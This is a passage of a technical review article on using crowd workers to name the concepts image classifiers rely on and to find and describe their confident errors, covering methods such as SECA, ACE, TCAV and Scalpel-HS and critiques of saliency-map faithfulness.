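# Using crowds to explain machine-learning models and find their unexpected failures

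## What crowds are asked to explain and what they are asked to find

In crowdsourced explanation, researchers ask people to name what a machine-learning model relies on when it makes predictions. In crowdsourced error discovery, they ask people to find the model's mistakes or to say what a group of mistakes has in common. Both practices took shape around 2011. Most of the people involved are crowd workers, who take short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and usually have no training in machine learning. Researchers turn to them because one developer can look at only so many cases and has only one person's idea of what might go wrong.

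Most of the models in these studies are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) tried out a method of explaining image models on the task of sorting photographs into ambulances and vans. For each photograph, a classifier for this task returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "ambulance, 0.97". *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* points out that users often take the score as a signal of how far to trust the label. But the score is only another output of the model. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions made at 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and users cannot tell from the score alone whether this is so.

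### Why a heatmap leaves work for people

Even if the classifier labels nearly every test photograph correctly, its developers may want to know how. An auditor might ask whether it responds to the red cross and the flashing lights, or to the blue sky behind many ambulances. Balayn and colleagues call this validation, because the auditor starts with a hypothesis. In exploration, the developer has no hypothesis and wants to find out what the model uses.

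The usual tool for images is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over one photograph that marks the pixels estimated to matter most to one prediction. A common way to compute it is to take the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score for "ambulance", for example, would change if that pixel changed slightly. Raw gradients give noisy maps, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their gradients. A saliency map is a local explanation, an account of one output on one input. Answering the auditor's question about the sky requires a global explanation, an account of what the model relies on across a whole class or dataset. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes heatmaps as inherently local, and collecting more of them does not by itself produce a global explanation.

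Suppose the map for one photograph of an ambulance highlights a patch on the side door. The patch might matter for its shape, its redness or its contrast with the white paint, and a person has to look at it and label it "red cross". A red cross is a concept, which means something people can name in an input, whether an object, a part, a colour or a relation. Another person might write "red plus sign" for the next photograph, and a person or a program must then decide that the two labels mean the same thing. Researchers can count how often the cross appears when the model predicts "ambulance", and how often when it predicts "van", only after this has been done for a few hundred photographs.

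Software was not good at extracting concepts from images in 2021. Balayn and colleagues show an automatic segmentation program that treated an entire ambulance as one region and labelled it a bus, which doesn't help someone who wants to know about its stripes and lights. They also ran ACE, a method that groups similar image patches without human help. One group contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach, so it could represent either the colour grey or parts of sharks. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, a 2026 workshop paper, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues still report that defining concepts by hand takes domain knowledge and effort, and that many automatic extractors produce noisy ones.

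People can also misread a heatmap when the choice is very simple. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment with captioned photographs, such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" beneath it. The researchers trained one model that depended on the caption and another that depended on the object, and confirmed this by testing each model with only one of the two present. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk then tried to tell from saliency maps which model used the caption and which used the object. Only 52% got it right, which is about chance. They were almost always right when shown scores for named concepts instead. The comparison was somewhat lopsided, because the concept scores came with names and the researchers had to supply example images for each concept beforehand. The experiment is good evidence that names help,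 but it did not test who could have found them.

### Attributes that people can name

In an early study, *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) examined whether the splits a computer finds between categories can be named at all. They wanted to build recognition systems out of visual properties such as "spotted" or "congested". They saw that an expert's list of properties is readable but may not separate the categories, while a computer can find splits that separate them very well but mean nothing to anyone.

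Their system worked in rounds:

1. It classified the training images with the attributes collected so far and noted which categories it confused.
2. It looked for a plane that divided the confused categories into two well-separated groups, in a space of measured features such as colour.
3. It estimated whether people could name that division, by comparing the plane with planes people had named before, and dropped the unpromising ones.
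4. It laid out 45 images in order across the plane and asked a person what changed from left to right.

Parikh and Grauman collected the human answers before running the experiments. With eight categories per dataset, there were 247 possible splits for each type of feature, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers saw each split. Each worker named the property and rated how obvious it was from 1 to 4. A split counted as nameable if its average rating exceeded 3. A later summary, *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes*, extends the method to the faces of six celebrities and reports a total of 25,000 responses.

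Workers could not name some useful splits, such as one that separated elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep from gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas. Even for the 50 most obvious splits, only about 12 of 20 workers gave the same word, and for the 50 subtlest, about 6 of 20 did. A classifier limited to the named splits was also less accurate than one free to use every split, which set the upper bound on accuracy.

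Parikh and Grauman were choosing features for a new recogniser, not explaining an already trained one, so their result applies here only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because if a trained model relies on something like the elephant-and-sheep split, workers who have to name it will probably choose the nearest word they have.

### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Paid error hunts began in the same year, when Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, paid workers to find web pages that an automatic filter would misjudge. They called these errors "unknown unknowns", a phrase borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld. The phrase has since had two meanings, which refer to different errors.

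In the technical sense, an unknown unknown is a confident error. An input x is a confident error when M(x) ≠ y and c > τ, where M(x) is the model's label, y is the true label, c is the model's confidence and τ is a threshold the researcher chooses. An error at low confidence is a known unknown, because the low score is a warning. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model whose training photographs show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the model can learn colour alone and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. The definition depends on τ: an ambulance labelled "van" at 0.85 counts at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A confident error also doesn't have to be a sign of a defect, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong one time in ten at a confidence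 of 0.9.

In its wider sense, an "unknown unknown" is any kind of error that the developers did not anticipate, whatever the model's confidence. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) applies the phrase to aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) uses it interchangeably with "systematic failures" and sets no condition on confidence. Practitioners tend to talk this way too. A software engineer interviewed for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) asked, "How do you know the unknowns that you're being unfair towards?" The engineer's own answer was to release the model and wait for complaints. In that study's survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only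 after deployment.

Confident errors and unexpected errors can each occur without the other. If developers know that every ambulance in their training photographs carries a red cross, they can foresee that the model will label an unmarked ambulance a van with 0.95 confidence. Adversarial noise is a real example of a foreseeable error. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, describe it as a known way to push image models into confident mistakes, so they asked the public for unmanipulated photographs instead. A model might also have a confidence of about 0.55 on ambulances photographed through a wet windscreen and get half of them wrong. If no one on the team had thought about rain, the team has missed a whole category of failure, even though none of those errors passes a confidence threshold of 0.8.

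Attenberg and colleagues wanted crowds to find errors that the model made confidently and that its developers had not anticipated. They paid most for errors at the highest confidence, and they also asked whether there was a kind of hate speech that the model's builders had not considered. Later research mostly kept only the confidence condition, including work on text classifiers such as *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024). A count of confident errors is therefore a poor measure of how many failures would still surprise the developers.

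### Finding errors and describing them

Identification means finding individual inputs on which the model fails, and characterisation means stating in words what a group of failures has in common. For the vehicle classifier, identification produces a set of misclassified photographs, and characterisation produces a sentence such as "it calls ambulances vans when the cross is out of view".

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, argue that earlier work concentrated on identification. In their example, a model mistook a kitchen for a conference room, and the saliency map highlighted a chair and the ceiling. They consider this explanation incomplete because it leaves out that the model ignored the oven, microwave, counter and sink. A developer who knows this can look for other kitchens on which the model will fail in the same way.

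A long list of errors can still describe a model's failures poorly. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five confident errors that one search strategy found in an image dataset. Most were tabby cats near a cage. All five were valid finds, but they showed only a small part of what the model got wrong.

Descriptions can also be wrong, because people readily see patterns in a handful of pictures. Cabrera and colleagues define a systematic failure in a way that can be tested, as a group of inputs that share a meaningful feature and on which the system errs significantly more often than it does overall. Someone who suspects that a system fails when an ambulance's cross is hidden can collect new photographs of ambulances without a visible cross and measure the error rate. Organisations seem to want this kind of proof.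 A product manager for a translation system, interviewed for the 2018 fairness study, said that a hundred examples of one problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept it and fix it.

### The jobs and the evidence they yield

Studies in this field give people six rather different jobs, and some studies combine several.

| Job | What a worker or user might do in the ambulance case | What the answers are evidence of |
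|---|---|---|
| Naming | Say what is in the marked part of a photograph | The words people use for regions that a saliency map picks out |
| Judging relevance | Rate how much a red cross matters to recognising an ambulance | What people think the class depends on |
| Supplying true labels | Say whether the vehicle is an ambulance or a van | Whether a particular prediction is wrong |
| Hunting for failures | Find an ambulance that the model will call a van | That such failures exist |
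| Reporting failures | Describe an error met while using the system | Which errors people notice, and their guesses at the cause |
| Testing an explanation | Say from a heatmap whether the model used the cross or the sky | Whether the explanation tells people what the model does |

Workers who name what a model relies on learn about the model only through the saliency map, so if the map marks the wrong pixels, even careful workers will name the wrong things. Relevance ratings don't describe the model, but they become useful when compared with the names, as Sharifi Noorian and colleagues do. Hunting for mistakes can't give an error rate, because people paid to find mistakes don't sample at random. User reports aren't a representative sample either, because they leave out errors that users didn't notice.

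When reading any of these studies, it helps to check who did the annotating, because the word "crowdsourced" in a title doesn't always mean that crowd workers did it. Balayn and colleagues, for example, annotated the saliency maps themselves in their main experiments to keep the ambiguities of crowd work out of the results.

The ground truth for an error is the true label, which may come from trusted judges or from an oracle, a source that the researchers assume is always right and that is often just the dataset's existing labels. Ground truth for an explanation is harder to establish, because nobody knows in advance what a trained model relies on. Balayn and colleagues therefore planted flaws in the training data, so that they knew what a correct explanation should reveal.

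Attenberg and colleagues compared their paid hunters with a random sample spread evenly over the model's confidence scores. They acknowledge that sampling only the cases where the model was least sure would have turned up more errors, but all of those errors would have been known unknowns.

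## Naming the concepts behind predictions: experiments with planted biases

Balayn and colleagues call their method SECA, short for "semantic concept extraction and analysis". People name what is in the regions that saliency maps mark in a few hundred photographs, and the method then tests which names go with which prediction. Soilis's master's thesis, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020), described an earlier version and the kind of question it should answer, such as whether a model that tells men from women associates the combination of a white bag and long hair with the female class. Soilis found that existing methods could not handle such combinations.

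### From heatmaps to a table of concepts

For the classifier of ambulances and vans, SECA first runs a random sample of photographs through the model. It then computes a SmoothGrad map for each prediction, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph.

Annotators then see each photograph with its map. They draw a box around every salient thing they recognise and enter a word for what it is ("cross") and words for its visible properties ("blue"). Boxing only the salient regions saves work and leaves out objects that, according to the map, the model ignored.

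People use different words for the same thing, so a program merges similar words. It corrects the spelling and converts each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It then groups words whose lists are close and replaces each word with the most central one in its group. This grouped "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach", but it also grouped lobster antennae with network equipment, because the embeddings carry no information about the photograph.

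The merged words become columns in a table with one row per photograph. "Cross", "orange" and "orange cross" each get a column, so a user can check whether the shape, the colour or the combination is associated with the prediction. A cell holds 1 if someone named that concept in a salient region and 0 otherwise. A 0 under "light" is ambiguous, because the ambulance may have no light, the map may not have highlighted it, or the annotator may have missed it.

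In the last step, SECA tests each column against the model's predictions. Suppose the sample has 150 photographs that the model called ambulances and 150 that it called vans, and the annotators found a salient light in 90 of the ambulances and 10 of the vans:

| | Predicted ambulance | Predicted van | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" salient | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| "Light" not salient | 60 | 140 | 200 |
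| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

If lights had nothing to do with the prediction, the 100 salient lights would split evenly, 50 and 50, and the other 200 photographs would split 100 and 100. Every cell is 40 away from its expected count. The chi-square statistic squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

χ² = 1600/50 + 1600/50 + 1600/100 + 1600/100 = 96

Chi-square grows with the number of photographs, so SECA converts it to Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association):

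V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

Here n is the number of photographs, and r and c are the numbers of rows and columns, leaving out the totals. In this case V = √(96/300), or about 0.57. V has no sign, so a user has to look at the counts to see that lights go with ambulances. With three classes, the user also can't tell from V which class is responsible.

SECA keeps a concept if the chi-square test is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is lenient. With 300 photographs, a concept with a Cramér's V of about 0.11 passes. One of the tables had 78 visual elements, so about four unrelated ones would pass by chance. Balayn and colleagues noticed that the concepts that looked irrelevant all had a V below 0.2, and left those out of their results.

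Users can also ask about combinations, such as "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis", and SECA adds a column for the answer and tests it in the same way. Association rules and decision trees search for longer combinations. Association rules score a combination by its lift, which is a label's frequency among photographs with the combination divided by its frequency among all photographs. In the example, 90% of photographs with a salient light are predicted ambulances, compared with 50% of all photographs, so the lift is 1.8. Decision trees split the photographs on one concept after another. Balayn and colleagues found that their trees overfitted because they had only 300 rows for 78 elements, and they advise using only the top levels.

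### What the planted biases showed

Balayn and colleagues planted the first four biases by printing text, in four different ways, on 49,000 photographs of pedestrians labelled male or female. They used two networks, Inception V3 and VGG16, already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

| Text on the photographs of each class | Strongest concepts SECA found (V) |
|---|---|
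| A date on one class, a date and time on the other | hour, minute (0.93) |
| A white date on one class, a yellow date on the other | yellow year (0.96), yellow (0.94), white (0.83) |
| A date alone, or date, time and city, on one class; date and time, or date and city, on the other | neither city nor minute (0.50), city without hour (0.46) |
| A white date or a yellow date and time on one class; a yellow date or a white date and time on the other | yellow hour, yellow minute (0.60), white minute (0.53) |

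SECA recovered all four patterns. The values around 0.5 for the city stamps are close to the maximum. If the two kinds of stamp were equally common within each class, "neither city nor minute" would describe half of one class and none of the other, and V could not exceed 0.58. In this design neither the city nor the time predicts the class by itself, so a method that tests only single concepts would find nothing. SECA's own statistical search could also miss the pattern, because it builds pairs only from concepts that have already passed the test individually. A user who thought to ask about the pair would still get the right answer.

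For a fifth dataset, Balayn and colleagues chose pedestrian photographs in which every man faced the camera and every woman faced away. The strongest concepts were hair for women, and neck, cheek and jaw for men. Without this selection, the strongest concepts were long hair, short hair and black hair. The researchers attributed the role of dark colours to the photographs all coming from Hong Kong.

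The fish experiment is less convincing. The classes were lobster, great white shark and tench, a freshwater fish that the photographs mostly show in anglers' hands. Balayn and colleagues compared a network trained on all of ImageNet with one that they trained further on these three classes. They expected the extra training to make the network rely more on backgrounds, but they did not alter any photographs, so the bias was an assumption. For the retrained network, SECA found water (0.70), grass (0.58), trees (0.47) and plate (0.35). They write that it did not identify these concepts as relevant for the original network, but only grass and trees are missing from their results for that network, which include water (0.60) and white plate (0.31).

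On vehicles, stripes were the strongest concept for the original network (0.50) and lights for the retrained one (0.61). Inception V3 and VGG16 shared seven of their top ten concepts, but in a different order.

In all of these tests, the authors did the annotating themselves, covering 300 photographs per task, and agreed beforehand on how specific the terms should be. They don't report hiding the planted bias from the annotators, and someone who knows that half the photographs have the time printed on them is likely to notice it in a blurry heatmap. The results show how well the statistics work when careful, informed people name the concepts.

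Another experiment tested how many photographs SECA needs by comparing concepts from small samples with concepts from 400 other photographs. About 100 were enough to recover the concepts with a V above 0.4, and 300 recovered nearly all of those above 0.2. The procedure therefore gives stable results, but they could still be wrong, since an error in the saliency maps would recur in both samples.

In SECA's evaluation, the evidence that the networks had learned the planted biases was a training accuracy close to 1, but networks can also reach high training accuracy by memorising. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks to over 95% accuracy on randomly shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to learn. A more direct check is to add the planted signal to new images and see whether the prediction changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be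 Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays and with photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the signal only if adding it moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the class paired with the signal. The pedestrian networks probably did learn the stamps, which were an easy shortcut, but a test like this would make SECA's evaluation stronger.

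### The comparison with automatic concepts

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, an automatic method. ACE scores its concepts with TCAV, an older method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

TCAV starts with a concept that the user already has in mind, such as "striped". The user supplies some photographs of striped things, as few as 30 in some of their experiments, and a set of random photographs. Each photograph produces a pattern of activations, a long list of numbers, in a chosen layer of the network. TCAV trains a simple linear classifier to separate the striped patterns from the random ones, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, v, represents the concept. For a photograph x of a zebra, TCAV then calculates

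S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the activation pattern and h is the rest of the network's calculation of the zebra score. S(x) is positive if a small step in the striped direction would raise that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Since any random set of photographs also produces some direction, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

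The user of TCAV has to think of the concept first. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method designed to remove this requirement. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments at three sizes, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It passes each segment through a network, groups segments with similar activations, removes the outliers and gives each group a TCAV score. A person then has to look at a group of segments and decide what they have in common.

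In SECA's evaluation, this person was again one of the authors, who kept a set of ten patches only if they could recognise a concept in at least five of them. Most of the concepts they recognised were colours. For the retrained fish network, ACE's list amounted to "white or light grey" and "white or beige", which might have been plates, faces or hands. SECA's list for the same network included the water, the grass and the lobster's claws.

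SECA's terms are more useful to a developer who wants to know which photographs to add. But the comparison favoured SECA, because the SECA team named the contents of their own boxes with the whole photograph in view and then judged whether a competitor's patches were recognisable. Ghorbani and colleagues got much better results for ACE from 30 participants, who saw the patches along with the photographs they came from. Participants correctly picked the odd one out among six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less on names. On average, 56% of participants described a group with the most common word for it or a synonym. ACE's groups therefore seem visually coherent, but people still have to name them, a task SECA was built to organise.

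The numbers from the two methods are not comparable either. A TCAV score of 0.99 means that a step towards the concept would raise the class score, even if only slightly, in 99% of photographs. A Cramér's V of 0.61 measures how strongly a name and a prediction are associated across photographs.

### When crowd workers do the naming

Balayn and colleagues ran a separate test with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker annotated ten photographs, which were shown with their saliency maps, and three workers saw each photograph. The workers lived in the UK or the US and had each completed at least 5,000 approved tasks. They rated the parts of the job as moderately difficult, between 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

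For the fish task, the researchers compared the crowd's concepts with their own. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that matched one of the researchers', and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found. The researchers repeated the comparison with coarser versions of their own terms. Rice and tomato were separate at the finest level, both food at the medium level, and both background at the coarsest level.

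| Detail of the authors' terms | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarsest | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the crowd's concepts had no match among the researchers' own. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to vocabulary. The program that matched concepts by the similarity of their word embeddings missed cases where people had described the same thing differently. For example, the researchers wrote "shellfish" and "sauce", while workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". Workers were also sometimes more precise, distinguishing dorsal from caudal fins where the researchers had only "fin". On this view, the crowd's results are about as correct as the researchers' own and use a richer vocabulary.

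The results partly support the vocabulary explanation. The crowd did find the main backgrounds, including water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters. Recall also rises as the authors' terms get coarser, as it should if vocabulary is the problem. But a recall of 1.00 at the coarsest level means little, because the authors' list by then consists largely of "lobster", "tench", "shark", "background" and some colours. Precision hardly improves, and stays at 0.57. The authors coarsened only their own terms, which would keep precision low even if the workers were right, so the figures can't separate mismatched words from mistakes. The authors say that most of the apparently missing concepts were there under other names, but they give no count. An independent reviewer could have checked the unmatched terms by hand.

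Some of the richer vocabulary may also be wrong. Balayn and colleagues mention that workers named fish species that the authors could not have named, such as muskellunge, carp and tench. But tench was supposed to be the only one of these fish in the dataset, and a muskellunge is a kind of pike.

The error in V matters more than how well the words match. The average error, 0.18, is larger than the 0.10 gap for water between the original and retrained fish networks. With annotations of this quality, an auditor could tell that water is associated with sharks, but probably not that one network depends on it more than another.

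The amount of work seems manageable for small problems. Workers took 28 minutes on average for ten photographs, so 300 photographs with three workers each would take about 42 hours. All the tests had two or three classes, and Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that problems with more classes might need more photographs. At 100 photographs per class, a model with a thousand classes would need around 14,000 hours. Scalpel-HS, a later system for describing confident errors, reuses the idea of naming salient regions, and other researchers have had language models do the naming.

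### Whether the model uses what the map marks

SECA measures whether people named a concept in salient regions more often for one prediction than for another. V can be high even if the model does not use the concept, and even if the saliency maps contain no information about the model. Balayn and colleagues nevertheless describe SECA's results as concepts that the model relies on.

Suppose lights are visible on 120 of 150 ambulances and 8 of 150 vans, and a useless saliency map has a 50% chance of marking each light. Annotators would then find about 60 salient lights on ambulances and 4 on vans. V would be 0.46, higher than the 0.39 that SECA reported for the cross on ambulances. This association would come entirely from the photographs, since ambulances have lights and vans usually don't. To rule this out, the researchers could have asked annotators to name the contents of random regions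 and checked how much higher V was for the salient ones, but they report no such comparison.

The case for SECA therefore depends on whether the maps are faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. The best-known tests of saliency methods, published by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, check something weaker. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal in both cases. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, stayed almost the same when the weights were random and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a model. Plain gradient maps changed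 in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled.

Balayn and colleagues chose SmoothGrad partly because it is sensitive to the model's parameters, which is a good reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes checks for this sensitivity as necessary but not sufficient. A saliency map can change when the weights change and still mark the wrong things. Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used constructed images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

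A planted signal allows a harder test, because researchers can show the same marked image to a network that uses the mark and to one that doesn't. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues did this for SmoothGrad. They compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the planted tag, using a measure of visual similarity with a maximum of 1:

| Task | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
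|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Whether the network used the tag made almost no difference for the knees and the dogs. TCAV raised fewer false alarms in the same study, but it could find a planted signal only when the researchers knew to test for it. All the methods did badly with a blurred background, which an annotator would also find hard to box and name.

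Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, got a similar result with five other methods. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, and trained networks that learned to use it. They trained other networks on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and others on photographs without watermarks. All the networks then classified the same test photographs with and without the watermark. In every case, the methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained 2% to 3%. The methods gave the watermark the most importance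 in the networks trained without it.

Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad, so their result may not apply to it, but the two studies together are a serious problem for SECA's stamp experiments. Printed text is conspicuous, and if the maps mark it whether or not the network uses it, annotators will box "hour" on every photograph that shows the time. Only one class shows the time, so V will be close to 1, and SECA would appear to recover the planted bias from a network that ignored it. The obvious control is to show stamped photographs to a network trained on clean ones and see whether "hour" disappears from the list. Balayn and colleagues do not report this control, but they link to their code on a companion page and offer the data on request, so someone could still run it.

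*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025), however, reports some evidence that saliency maps averaged by concept do respond to what a network has learned. The method is much like SECA but uses a segmentation program instead of people. The program finds regions that match a list of twelve names, and the method averages the saliency in each region. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on varying shares of the zebra photographs in a training set of horses and zebras, then tested every network on photographs that all had watermarks. The watermark ranked higher when more of the training photographs had carried it. It stood out once about 15% of zebras had a watermark, while accuracy on clean and watermarked photographs stayed fairly similar up to about 25%. Hinns and Martens see this as early detection of a shortcut. Given the results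 of Clark and colleagues, it could also be partly a false alarm, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

SECA's best evidence is also of this kind. The lists of concepts differed between networks given the same classes of photograph, as with stripes and lights on the vehicles, and conspicuous objects alone can't easily explain the difference. The differences were modest, though, and came from informed annotators.

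### Changing the concept to see what happens

Even with a perfectly faithful map, a named concept may not be what the prediction depends on. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that registers "has red plumage" on every photograph of a cardinal, although its prediction depends on the crest. SECA's separate columns for objects and attributes help distinguish the two only if the photographs include some crests without red feathers and some red feathers without crests.

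Finding out requires changing one of them and leaving the other alone, which SECA never does. Ghorbani and colleagues did something similar with ACE's concepts. When they removed the patches belonging to the five most important concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. They used removing concepts in random order as a baseline. TCAV also estimates how the network would respond to a change, but the change is a tiny step inside the network, and the direction for "red" may overlap with the direction for "crest".

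*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammogram classifiers, includes a test that would suit SECA well. The researchers fill in a lesion with an imitation of the surrounding tissue and measure how far the classifier's score drops. They then subtract the average drop from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the result is above zero, the classifier relies on the lesion more than on random tissue. For ambulances, a researcher could paint over the light with the colour of the roof, do the same to patches of equal size elsewhere on the vehicle, and compare the drops in score. This would take little extra work because SECA's annotators have already drawn the boxes.

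*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results of such tests depend on how large the altered patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks confidence in the predicted class or the true one. For example, a badly painted roof might lower the score just because it looks strange.

Rountree and colleagues add new layers to an existing network and train them so that the output passes through named concepts. They can then switch a concept off and measure the effect without editing photographs. But they state that these effects hold within the new layers, so the method does not show what the original network was doing.

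Concepts also affect one another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) argues that changing one concept requires a model of how it influences the others. Removing the water from a photograph of a shark, for example, also removes most of the blue, so a drop in the model's score for "shark" could be due to either change.

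## Describing confident errors by what the model used and missed

SECA lists the concepts that go with a prediction, whether right or wrong. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues wanted to describe confident errors in particular. Their method, Scalpel-HS, keeps SECA's naming task and adds another, in which workers specify what the model should have used. In their example of the kitchen mistaken for a conference room, the chair and the ceiling are what the model "really knows", and the oven and the sink are among the things it "should know".

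The term "really knows" is too strong, because the list comes from a SmoothGrad map, as in SECA, and such maps can highlight conspicuous things that a network ignores. What the model "should know" is a human opinion about kitchens and isn't measured from the model.

### How Scalpel-HS builds a description

The method starts with a trained classifier and more images than people could annotate. Programs do the first four steps:

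1. A scene-graph extractor called Neural Motifs lists the objects in each image and the relations between them, such as "oven in room". Relations matter because a sink next to an oven suggests a kitchen, while a sink next to a mirror suggests a bathroom.
2. SmoothGrad computes a saliency map for the classifier's prediction.
3. A second network converts each scene graph into a list of numbers that combines what the objects look like with word embeddings of their labels. Rooms with similar contents get similar lists.
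4. The method chooses B representative images, where B is the number the researchers can afford to have annotated, and assigns every other image to the nearest representative. This divides the images into B partitions.

The method looks for the representatives that make the total distance as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ d(fᵢ, f_r(i)), where d(f, g) = 1 − (f · g) / (‖f‖ ‖g‖)

Here fᵢ is the list of numbers for image i, and r(i) is the representative of its partition. Trying every possible set of representatives is infeasible, so a genetic algorithm starts with 100 random sets and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

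People then work only on the representatives. In the should-know task, a worker sees the image with its scene graph and deletes the extractor's mistakes. The worker rates from 1 to 20 how relevant each remaining concept is to recognising the scene, adds missing concepts by drawing a box and typing a name, and finally ticks the smallest set of concepts that would be enough to identify the room. Checking a ready-made list is easier than thinking of concepts from scratch. It also makes the vocabulary of the answers more consistent, which SECA's crowd test lacked.

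The really-knows task extends SECA's naming task by having workers also record relations between the highlighted objects and rate, from 1 to 20, how relevant each highlighted concept is to the scene.

Comparing the answers gives descriptions as triples of the true class, a signed concept, and the predicted class. (Conference Room, +sofa, Living Room) means the model classified a conference room as a living room because it relied on a sofa, a spurious concept here. (Kitchen, −oven, Conference Room) means it classified a kitchen as a conference room because it missed the oven.

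Scalpel-HS then extends each description to images that nobody has annotated. If a representative kitchen image is a confident error with the description "−oven", the method flags the other images in its partition on which the model's confidence is above a threshold, and assumes that the same description applies to them. This saves a great deal of work if similar images fail for similar reasons. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already given each of their partitions a short readable description, but theirs summarised the images and did not compare what the model used with what people expected.

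### Finding the planted errors

Like Balayn and colleagues, the Scalpel-HS team planted flaws in the training data. They trained two common types of image network, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 photographs from a collection called Places. The photographs showed nine kinds of indoor scene: bathrooms, bedrooms, conference rooms, dining rooms, dorm rooms, hospital rooms, kindergartens, kitchens and living rooms.

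To plant a spurious concept, the researchers removed it from the training images of every class but one. For example, people appeared only in images of kindergartens, so the network would tend to label a conference room full of people as a kindergarten. To plant a missing concept, they removed it from the images of one class only, such as ovens from kitchens. They planted three spurious concepts and six missing ones.

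They tested the networks on other photographs from Places and on about 3,200 from MIT67, a separate collection of indoor scenes. The method chose 300 representative photographs from each test set. The researchers recruited 300 workers for each task through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and allowed each worker to do only one task. Each worker earned $1.15, which implies about seven minutes of work at the study's hourly rate. Few workers could have annotated many rooms in that time, so most descriptions probably depend on one or two people. The researchers checked a random sample of the answers and found them satisfactory. Sharifi Noorian (2025), in *From Recognition to Understanding*, a dissertation that reprints the study, adds that fatigue and differences between annotators make it hard to get consistent answers.

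The main competitor was UUB, Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, which queries an oracle about individual images and learns which partitions are worth searching. Precision is the share of flagged images that were confident errors, and recall is the share of all confident errors that a method flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

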